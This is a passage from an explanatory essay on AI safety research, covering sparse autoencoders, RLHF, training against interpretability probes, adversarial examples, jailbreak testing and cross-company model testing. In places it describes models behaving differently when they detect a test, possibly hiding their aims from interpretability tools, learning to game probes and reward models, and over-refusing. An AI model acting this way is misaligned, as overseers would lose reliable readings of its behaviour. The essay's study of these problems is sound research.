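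This is somewhat reassuring for an engineer, since most of what affects prediction is stable. An assessor should be more careful, because the experiment measured the effect on ordinary text, and a feature that matters only when a model is about to do something harmful could be rare and have almost no effect on average. Like Regnault's test of thermometers, a test of stability can also discredit an entry but not confirm it, since an entry that returns in every run may still be a product of the method.

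### Does the size of the dictionary matter?

The person training an autoencoder has to choose how many entries its dictionary will have, and this number changes what the autoencoder finds. In a small dictionary, one entry may respond to the word "bank" in any sense. A larger dictionary may usefully split that entry into one for investment banks and another for river banks, or it may make an unhelpful split into several entries that react to the spelling.

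*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) examined such changes in two ways. Comparing dictionaries of different sizes showed that some entries in the larger one resembled entries in the smaller one, while others captured something the smaller one had missed. Training another autoencoder on the dictionary entries broke them down into further meaningful parts. The entries are therefore divisible, and a bigger dictionary is unlikely to reach a final set of indivisible ones. The paper calls the choice of size subjective and recommends trying several for each task.

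Another fault, called absorption, results directly from the penalty. Suppose the model's activity on the word "short" contains one unit of the feature "starts with S" and one unit of the feature "short", in directions at right angles. Using a separate entry for each feature would incur a penalty of 2λ. But if the entry for "short" points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same activity alone with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The entry for "starts with S" then does not activate on "short", though it still activates on other words that begin with S. An entry for deception could likewise fail to activate on the kinds of deception that have their own, more specific entries.

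### Comparisons with simpler methods

Researchers who had worked on these faults still hoped the tool would be good enough for practical work. The most influential test came from Google DeepMind, which had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team published mostly negative results.

They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. The rival method was a linear probe, which is about the simplest classifier there is. A researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, and a program finds weights w and a constant c for which

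score = w · x + c

is high for the harmful ones. The probe can draw on every number in x. The autoencoder's version could use only a few entries of f. Smith and colleagues expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the test prompts contained new jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get round a model's refusals. They also turned harmful-looking prompts into innocent ones, for example by asking the model only for synonyms of the main words. They measured performance as the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one.

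The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. Single dictionary entries did clearly worse and could not fit even the training set. About 20 entries together did well on familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more than the probe's on the new ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

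To find out where the information was lost, they also trained probes on the reconstructed activations x̂ instead of the originals x. Performance fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on the new ones, or 0.039 after the extra chat training. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered mostly in unfamiliar cases, which are the ones a safety monitor most needs to get right.

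The tool did have one success. Among the entries that best separated the two groups of prompts, the team noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team removed this and similar clues before the main comparison, so the winning probe had benefited from the autoencoder.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached similar conclusions across a wide range of data sets. Simple methods matched the autoencoders even at finding misleading clues in data, where DeepMind's autoencoders had done well. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, reports that these results are much more negative than the group's preliminary ones, and that better reconstruction may not mean better performance on tasks people care about. Senthooran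 Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both this work and the DeepMind study, so the two are not fully independent. But Smith and colleagues also list disappointing results from other groups in making models forget information, steering their behaviour and detecting deception. However, an Anthropic team found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology when it used each entry's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

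Smith and colleagues were unsure why their autoencoders had done worse in the comparison. The autoencoders may have been poorly trained and missed the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple concept in the model, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not contain it.

One commenter on their post took the second possibility further, suggesting that the model may have its own category that overlaps almost entirely with what people mean by harmful intent. A probe learns the human category because people supplied the labels, while an autoencoder might find the model's. The commenter proposed testing whether the autoencoder's entries predict what the model will do next, such as refuse. This is a good suggestion because a company needs the human category to block harmful requests, but someone predicting the model's behavior may need the model's own, and a single score mixes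 these two uses together.

### What interpretability benchmarks count as correct

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so a shared benchmark has to use another standard of correctness.

| Standard | Typical test | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded activity | How closely x̂ matches x | Entries that mean nothing to a person |
| Another language model | Whether it can tell from an entry's description which texts activate it | A few important entries that nobody can describe |
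| Human labels | Whether the entry for "starts with S" responds to every such word | A concept that people use but the network does not |
| Something planted | Whether auditors can find a goal that researchers trained into a model | Failure on faults that arise naturally |

SAEBench, the best-known collection of such tests, measures several of these properties, including whether an autoencoder can help remove knowledge from a model. That test grew out of another group's negative result. Barez and colleagues report that the ranking of designs depends on the measure. They also warn that two designs may differ less than two training runs of the same design with different random seeds, a possibility few comparisons have properly checked.

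Descriptions written by another language model are inexpensive, so researchers use them for thousands of entries, but the average score can be badly misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most entries respond to particular pairs of words, while a few unreadable ones rebuild x by themselves. If 768 of 16,384 entries are unreadable and always active, and the readable entries score 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.95. But if only one readable entry is active at a time, an average weighted by how often each entry is active falls to about 0.001. Other researchers have obtained plausible descriptions from autoencoders trained on networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing. A readable description is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the feature it describes.

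The clearest tests of sparse autoencoders use models with deliberately planted faults. Sam Marks, who has used sparse autoencoders in his own research, helped run an exercise in which teams audited a model without knowing what hidden goal the organisers had trained into it. The autoencoders helped, but Marks later reported that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was also a good way to find the goal. Researchers could compare the two methods without agreeing on what a feature is.

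### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Results like these sharpened a disagreement about what interpretability is for. The survey by Barez and colleagues distinguishes an ambitious camp, which wants to reverse-engineer a model completely, from a pragmatic camp, which wants methods that measurably help with safety problems, whether or not they look inside the model. The survey draws mainly on Nanda and his colleagues for the pragmatic view and on Leo Gao, who had earlier helped develop TopK autoencoders, for the ambitious view.

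The pragmatists' best argument is that a method can be useful long before anyone understands the whole model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs that it was being tested, which made its safety results hard to interpret. Without explaining how the model recognises a test, researchers found a direction in its internal activity that they could use to suppress this recognition, and then observed how it behaved. Researchers who work on tasks with measurable outcomes also find out early when a method is failing, as the team at DeepMind did.

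Those who favour the ambitious approach reply that partial understanding can reveal a fault but can never rule one out. A future system might conceal its aims in the part of its activity that a convenient tool misses, so only a nearly complete account would justify saying that nothing is hidden. This argument is the stronger one about what a guarantee would require, but it does not show that anyone can produce one. In one experiment with an 18-layer model, researchers replaced a major part of every layer with a reconstruction built from dictionary entries. The altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short, and proposes starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

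The two camps can accept all of DeepMind's figures and still disagree about what follows from them. Smith and colleagues reasoned that autoencoders should already let people do something new if they were ever going to support ambitious aims. Since they mostly did not, the team made fundamental work on them a lower priority, but kept them for exploring data and puzzling behaviour. Someone with ambitious aims can instead treat the information missing from x̂ as a measure of how much autoencoders need to improve. Smith and colleagues themselves say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that further work could fix.

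Marks also thinks that even a perfect dictionary might not have beaten the probe, because the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers work better in new situations when they depend on only a few concepts. In his view, the results count against interpretability in general more than against sparse autoencoders. People have less need to look inside a model for a job that a plain classifier does well. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the team also changed direction because of the tool's known faults and a shortage of convincing successes elsewhere. Detecting harmful intent was a task people cared about, and the probe did much better at it than the sparse autoencoders.

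Marks also described the kind of test he would find fairer. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues used a classifier that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, partly by relying on their gender. A person read through the dictionary entries and removed those related to gender. An ordinary probe would have needed examples of people whose gender did not fit the pattern for their occupation, but this method did not. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

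He had never expected a dictionary to list every feature, and he treated the tool as a fancy way of sorting a model's activity into groups. He agreed that people who had hoped for a full list had much more reason to change their minds. As with benchmarks, how bad the news was depended on what someone had wanted the tool for.

### The position in late 2026

In their survey, Barez and colleagues, who come from universities, Anthropic, EleutherAI and several other organisations, describe sparse autoencoders as a standard tool with systematic faults. They advise researchers to present a dictionary as one workable approximation, not as the model's true features. Paulo and Belrose had recommended much the same in 2025. Barez and colleagues also want researchers to report how many dictionary entries reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed, and how many are never active. In a badly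 tuned autoencoder, up to half can be never active. They say a probe or another method that learns from labelled examples may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept to look for.

People who follow that advice can share the tool without agreeing on what a feature is, but they give up the use that first attracted many safety researchers. If a dictionary is only one of several possible approximations, finding no features related to deception in it is poor evidence that the model is honest.

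Some researchers are now trying to make the assumptions true instead of testing them. They fix a dictionary and retrain the language model around it, so that the model's activity is a sum of a few entries. If they also keep the entries nearly at right angles to each other, each pattern of activity has only one description, which removes the ambiguity in the toy example. Other groups build models that are sparse from the start. An assessor could interpret such a model with more confidence, but a developer would have to accept the retraining and any loss of performance. Findings about the retrained model also would not necessarily apply to the original.

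## Safety methods that also improve capabilities

Developers are reluctant to give up performance for safety, but some safety methods improve performance. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed to make AI systems do what people want. Chatbot developers soon adopted it, and neither group needed a theory of deep learning to share it. That seems to support the view that different aims, not different theories, divide safety and capabilities researchers, and that both groups will readily adopt a method that serves both aims. However, some safety researchers who share the aims of the people who developed RLHF think it was adopted too readily.

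### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. Somebody has to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for cleaning a table. The program may also satisfy the formula without doing what that person wanted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the reward formula with people's choices. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, had a capabilities aim, to extend reinforcement learning to more kinds of task, and a safety aim, to address worries that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from ours.

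People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would predict their choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If one clip's predicted reward is 1 higher than another's, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73 per cent, rising to 88 per cent for a difference of 2. A second network, which controlled a simulated robot or played a game, learned at the same time to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach the robot a backflip. Earlier researchers had also trained programs on human comparisons, but on much simpler tasks.

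OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps.

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
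3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers earn a high predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The roughly 40 contractors who did the work preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The third step took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, whereas training GPT-3 had taken 3,640.

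To an engineer, InstructGPT's training was a cheap way to make a model more useful. A safety assessor could agree and still worry, because InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when the result could be harmful. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but many more than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic.

Ouyang and colleagues considered the low cost good for safety too. Their first version did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading and translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training. They argued that developers might not adopt a safety method with a high tax. By that reasoning, a good safety method should appeal even to people who care little about safety, and the critics were worried about that appeal.

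### Did RLHF help safety or speed up products?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF. After its success, Christiano (2023) defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. When he started, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in the deeper problems with doing so. He expected such problems because people may be unable to judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a system might behave well until it is able to do serious harm. Many of the proposed remedies, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems, use the same techniques as RLHF, so he thought somebody had to build the simple version first. He did not claim that all progress in RLHF is progress in safety.

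Christiano also thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that companies would have developed RLHF eventually. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He thought holding back useful methods might even backfire, because people would underestimate what AI could do and then advance it more abruptly once they found out.

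The sharpest disagreement in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was about how much RLHF had sped up capabilities research. One commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano found that implausible until he learned that the commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the extra $10 billion only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter thought the effect was larger, because a greater share of the extra money than usual would go directly into building artificial general intelligence.

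They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success to credit to RLHF. OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on answers that people had rated highly and the other with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might also differ in their original training data, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". If Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method instead of RLHF, then RLHF had made the difference between a product and a failure, but that account of Sydney's training was an outsider's guess.

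The critic also argued that safety researchers achieved nothing by developing RLHF first if other people would have developed it anyway, and that if they would not have, the method's effect on capabilities counts against it. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters in either case, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He was right that the critic's dilemma fails, but his defence depends on estimates that nobody could check.

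In this part of the dispute, the two sides wanted the same things but disagreed about economics and about what other people would have done. A theory of deep learning would not settle this, since it could not predict how much investors would have spent without ChatGPT.

A smaller part of the dispute did depend on how neural networks behave. Another commenter preferred models that only predict text, because their behaviour stays close to what people might write. RLHF rewards a model for results, so it could lead to behaviour that no person would have produced. Christiano thought that any difference in safety was probably small and that only experiments could establish it. A good theory of what training does to a model would help here. Without one, both sides had little more than intuition and a few examples.

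### Should interpretability researchers publish?

In 2023 safety researchers began to ask whether interpretability research, too, might speed up capabilities research, before it had produced anything as popular as ChatGPT. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a forum post that collected several researchers' opinions, describes three ways this could happen. A finding might improve models directly, it might give somebody else an idea, or the tools might help engineers find out more quickly whether a change had worked. But publishing also brings criticism and new recruits, which safety research needs.

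The post recommends deciding case by case how widely to share a finding. A finding with obvious uses for building better models might go only to a few trusted colleagues. Less risky work could go on a safety forum, and the safest into a public preprint or a conference paper. Neel Nanda thought choosing the right research mattered more than deciding how widely to share it, and opposed secrecy because the field was young and needed people. Another contributor thought that detecting deception reliably would require understanding a language model well enough to write one by hand, and that anyone who understood models that well could probably improve them enormously. This contributor wanted researchers to agree on confidentiality rules before they needed them.

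If tools become more useful for capabilities as they become more useful for safety, the lack of harm so far is not very reassuring, because the tools may have been too weak for either purpose. A commenter objected that interpretability needs no special caution. The commenter said researchers in any area might hold back a result they strongly suspect would advance capabilities, but saw no reason to expect such results from interpretability in particular.

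Safety research has contributed to capabilities in at least one documented case. *Interpretability externalities case study* describes H3, a language model design from December 2022. In an ordinary transformer, the work of comparing every word with the others grows with the square of the text's length n, but in H3 it grows as n log n. For a text of 100,000 words, ignoring constant factors, that is about 1.7 million steps instead of 10 billion. H3's designers credited Anthropic's research on "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. A later design called Hyena built on H3 and drew on the same research.

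A commenter replied that, as far as they knew, no improvement of this kind had lasted in the leading models. That is some evidence that the danger was small in 2023, but the commenter also pointed out that a single lasting success could have a very large effect. The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* counts informal studies of attention, the mechanism that compares words, as interpretability. Some of these studies examined "attention sinks", words that attract much of a model's attention whatever they mean. According to the essay, such studies led to numerous fundamental improvements. Someone who counts only formal attempts to reverse-engineer a network would find far fewer examples.

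Another commenter on H3 argued that interpretability probably does net harm because capabilities researchers, who are more numerous and have easier problems, will make more use of any general discovery than safety researchers will. They recommended studying only questions specific to safety, such as what a model values. One reply was that a discovery may add little to capabilities if there are already many ways to improve them, but could be invaluable if it provides the first workable way to make models safe. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is stronger depends on how many other ways there are to make models more capable. Researchers might be able to estimate that number if they had a theory that predicted which designs would work.

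### Training on interpretability signals

By 2026 researchers were using interpretability directly in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire tried to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B, an open chat model. They first had a stronger model with web search check claims in Gemma's answers, then trained probes to predict the verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flagged a claim, the model in training had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Further probes graded the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning used these grades as part of the reward. The probes cost about one-ninetieth as much to run as the stronger model.

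By the company's own figures, the complete system made false claims 58 per cent less often. The new training made the model itself more accurate, but accounted for only 10 of the 58 points. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into an answer while the model was still writing it, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The full 58 per cent is a reasonable figure for a company choosing a product, but an assessor who wants to know how the model behaves without the monitoring should use the 10 points from training.

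*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other methods that take rewards from a model's internal activity, including one that uses a score from the last token of an answer.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) analyze the pairs of preferred and rejected answers that developers use for training. They use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are more common in one group than in the other. They found that training on the preferences in Dolci, a commonly used public data set, made a model easier to jailbreak.

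To explain how to remove an unwanted lesson, they start from a standard result. If π₀(y) is a model's chance of giving an answer y before training, and r(y) is the reward, the best possible model after training gives that answer with a chance

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose a plain answer and a flattering one are equally likely at first, the plain one earns a reward of 1 and the flattering one earns 1.5, and β is 0.5. After training, the flattering answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the plain one. A developer who can measure flattery with a score s can replace the reward with

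r′ = r − λs,

where λ sets the size of the correction. If the correction takes 0.8 off the flattering answer and nothing off the plain one, the plain answer ends up about 1.8 times as likely.

Bhalla and colleagues compare this with three other interventions, some of which build on methods from 2025. A developer can push the model's internal activity towards flattery during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. A prompt that asks for flattery during training has a similar effect, because the model learns to flatter only when asked. The developer can also remove the flattering examples. In one test, the team altered 5 per cent of the training prompts to teach Llama 3.1 8B traits such as overconfidence and formality, then tried to prevent the model from learning them. The interventions greatly reduced the traits, though removing individual words was less reliable for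 broad traits.

Reversing the correction strengthens a trait instead of weakening it. The team used the approach both to improve a model's safeguards and to make a model more playful. A safety team and a product team could therefore share the whole procedure, including its measurements, and differ only in which traits they encourage.

### Can training spoil the instrument?

Using an interpretability tool in training may make the tool less reliable as a measure. A commenter on Christiano's post described two imaginary models. The first is rewarded when probes on its internal activity indicate that it is being truthful. The second is trained without the probes to copy the first model's answers exactly. Both write the same text, but the first will probably score higher on the probes, because training rewarded any change that raised its score, whether or not the change made the model more truthful.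 An assessor who relied on those scores might be worse off than one with no probes.

Prasad and colleagues avoid the simplest version of this problem. During training, their reward probes read the internal activity of the original model as it processes the new model's text. The original model stays fixed, so the new model can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by changing its own internal activity.

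That answers the commenter's example well, but the new model might still learn wording that misleads the original one. Christiano and colleagues met a similar problem in 2017, when programs could exploit mistakes in the network that predicted people's choices. They found that collecting new human comparisons throughout training prevented this. Goodfire could likewise keep checking its probes against the stronger model with web search, though that would reduce the savings.

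Inspecting the data first, as Bhalla and colleagues do, does not train the model to influence the tool's readings unless a developer then trains against what the tool found. Another precaution, recommended in the 2023 post on publishing, is to reserve some tests and never train on them. Even if an assessor and a developer agree completely about how a tool works, the assessor therefore has a reason not to share it, because the developer wants to use it to improve the model and the assessor wants a reading the model has not learned to influence.

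Different aims are an obstacle to sharing in this case, but the theory matters too, because how long a probe stays accurate as a network is trained depends on how neural networks work. If researchers knew that a certain kind of training left a probe accurate, the assessor could share the probe.

### What can rivals safely share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask this about countries such as the United States and China. They consider four risks. Cooperation might

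- advance the most capable AI systems in the world;
- help a rival's AI more than one's own;
- reveal secrets about other sensitive technology;
- give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a way into shared software.

They cite RLHF as a safety technique that also makes models perform better.

They judge two areas comparatively easy by these criteria: research on verifying claims, such as how much computation went into a training run, and writing common protocols. Checking a known claim need not reveal anything new, and protocols mostly record what everyone already knows. They are more cautious about shared computing facilities and methods for evaluating models. An evaluator has to get the best possible performance out of a model to find the limits of its abilities, and the same techniques can improve a product. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began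 as a prompt that raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of competing AI companies. It defines "areas of mutual interest" as research products and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. The first example it gives for AI is carefully defined risk thresholds, the points at which a danger calls for action.

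Two groups can share a method when one's gain is not the other's loss, even if their aims differ. Boeing and Airbus keep many things from each other because both aim to sell aircraft. Safety and capabilities researchers have different aims but can often share a method because neither loses when the other uses it.

The table below applies both sets of criteria to three cases that neither document rates: TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions; a published sparse autoencoder for an open model; and an automated jailbreak search, in which one language model keeps rewording a forbidden request until another answers it.

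| Question | TruthfulQA | Sparse autoencoder | Automated jailbreak search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would sharing it advance the most capable systems? | Hardly, unless developers compete for the score | Possibly, because its entries can guide training | Probably not much |
| Would it help a rival more? | No | Perhaps, if the rival has more computing power to use it | Yes, if it works better against one's own model |
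| Would it reveal secrets? | No | Not for an open model | Yes, if the requests draw on secret knowledge, for example about weapons |
| Could a partner use it to do harm? | Hardly | Yes, for example by finding and suppressing a model's tendency to refuse | Yes, until developers fix the weaknesses it finds |
| Is sharing in everyone's interest? | Yes | Yes for finding faults, less clearly for improving products | Yes for the procedure and the repairs, but not for working attacks |

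TruthfulQA is the easiest to share, but its public answers can end up in training data, as SWE-bench Verified's did. Neither set of criteria covers that risk. Ren and colleagues also found that more capable models tend to score higher on TruthfulQA anyway, so competition for a high score would do less for safety than it seems.

The autoencoder is the hardest method to judge because its effects depend so much on how people use it. Bhalla and colleagues used the same kind of dictionary to improve safeguards and to make a model more playful. The judgment would differ for a company's private model, because outsiders could use the dictionary only if they could also see the model's internal activity, and few companies would let a competitor do that.

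People can share a procedure for finding jailbreaks without sharing every jailbreak it finds. Two companies could run the same program on their own models and tell each other which kinds of weakness they found, while keeping the successful prompts private until both had repaired their models. They would not need to agree about why the prompts worked, but they would have to trust each other to report what they found.

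## Red-teaming, joint testing and the argument that a system is safe

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a system behaves badly, and companies share its results when they tell each other about jailbreaks. Deep learning researchers first did large-scale red-teaming on image classifiers. In 2013 they discovered adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network name the wrong object. Researchers now have a standard test for this weakness but still disagree about why it exists.

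### Why adversarial examples exist

The researchers who discovered adversarial examples attributed them to the complicated, nonlinear way deep networks respond to images. According to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), they pictured small pockets of error that random sampling would hardly ever hit. Szegedy, one of those researchers, later argued almost the opposite with Goodfellow and Shlens in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They thought networks were vulnerable because they behave too much like simple linear formulas.

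Suppose a linear classifier takes a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Researchers usually allow each number to change by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. Random changes of that size are harmless on average because they mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.017. In the worst case, every change moves the total in the same direction, shifting it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, which is more than fifty times as much.

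*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption behind this explanation by calculating exactly where a network's response bends between a picture and its altered version. If the response were linear, both pictures would lie on the same straight stretch. They lay on different ones, and the response bent more often in the adversarial direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. The result does rule out exact linearity, but a response with many slight bends can still be nearly linear, which may be all that Goodfellow and colleagues needed.

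According to the survey, several widely used attacks and defences were based on the linear explanation despite the criticism. Researchers who rejected the explanation could still use the tests it had inspired, so in this case the method survived without its theory.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to the data. They argued that pictures contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that do help to predict the label. Suppose y is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The usefulness of a feature f is the average of y·f(x), and its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value that y·f(x + δ) can reach under any permitted change δ. Imagine ear shape has a usefulness of 0.7, which permitted changes can lower by at most 0.1, and a faint texture has a usefulness of 0.8, which they can lower by 1.5.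 Ordinary training favours the texture because its usefulness is higher. But the robust usefulness of ear shape is 0.6, while that of the texture is −0.7, which means that in the worst case the texture points to the wrong animal.

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures imperceptibly so that an existing network mistook each one for another class, then relabelled the pictures to match the mistakes. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. With randomly chosen wrong labels, it got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In another version, each class always received the same wrong label, so a network relying on the features a person could see would learn to give wrong answers. The network trained on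 this version still got 43.7 per cent right.

This would be hard to explain if the changes were meaningless noise. However, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also have other causes, and that another researcher had built some that do not rely on such features.

If a network's design makes it vulnerable to adversarial examples, a different design might fix the problem, but if the vulnerability comes from the data, any network trained only for accuracy will tend to have it. The same altered picture often fools networks with different designs, but both explanations predict this, so it doesn't show which is right.

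Six years later, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) still found no consensus. It proposed that superposition makes networks vulnerable because many small overlaps between features can add up to a large error. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition made a network more vulnerable, and training it to resist attack reduced the superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in a real image network, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder instead. The evidence from real networks therefore depends on a tool whose assumptions are in dispute. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more modest claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

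### What the shared test achieved

Researchers needed a common test because they kept overestimating their own defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on an effect that defeated the usual attacks without making the network much safer. By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on the subject, and it was often unclear which defences worked.

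Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under every permitted change. They fixed the size of the changes, ran the same four attacks on every entry themselves, and invited outsiders to try stronger ones. They also excluded three kinds of network, including those that respond at random, because standard attacks tend to fail on them even when they are not robust. To write these rules, they needed a theory of the instrument, in this case an understanding of how attacks fail, but not an explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Supporters of any such explanation could enter a defence and accept its score.

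A successful attack proves that the network fails on that picture, but a better attack might succeed on pictures where the first attack failed, so the measured score is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Calculating the true accuracy is impractical for large networks, and the methods that guarantee a lower limit often set it far too low.

In 2021 the best CIFAR-10 entry had a robust accuracy of 66.56 per cent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28 per cent for the current leader, which also gets 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures right. Robust accuracy has improved slowly, and the best network still fails on about a quarter of the pictures under changes that people can hardly see.

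Bunzel's main concern is what these defences cost. He compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design.

| Pictures and permitted change | Robust networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered pictures (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) | Mean gap to a similar ordinary network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value limited | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, overall change limited | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −3.5 |
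| CIFAR-100, each value limited | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, each value limited | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −8.5 |

The gaps are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half the networks. Still, they help to explain why companies adopted these defences less eagerly than RLHF, which made products better. An engineer can accept every score in the ranking and still reasonably decide that a robust network isn't worth the lost accuracy.

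Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, consider even this "toy" problem largely unsolved, and think that language models have made matters worse. With pictures, researchers could agree on what counts as a small change and a wrong answer. Text has no comparable limit, because a model should never give dangerous help, however someone words the request. "Harmful" has no formal definition either. People still find the worst cases more reliably than automated searches do, so a standard set of attacks is less informative than it was for pictures. Companies also update their models without saying so, so an outsider who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

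### Testing one another's language models

Developers can overcome some of these obstacles by giving each other access. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused far less often but gave more false answers. Which behaviour is safer depends on how much harm a refusal does. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 6 wrong, while another answers 90 and gets 27 wrong. The first model makes fewer errors, but it gives only 24 correct answers, compared with 63 from the second. A hospital and a search company could both accept these results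 and still choose different models.

Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did well on most of Anthropic's tests. OpenAI cautioned that exact comparisons would be hard to make fairly, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. Testing each other's models was still a useful check, because a company that designs both a model and its tests may overlook the same fault in both.

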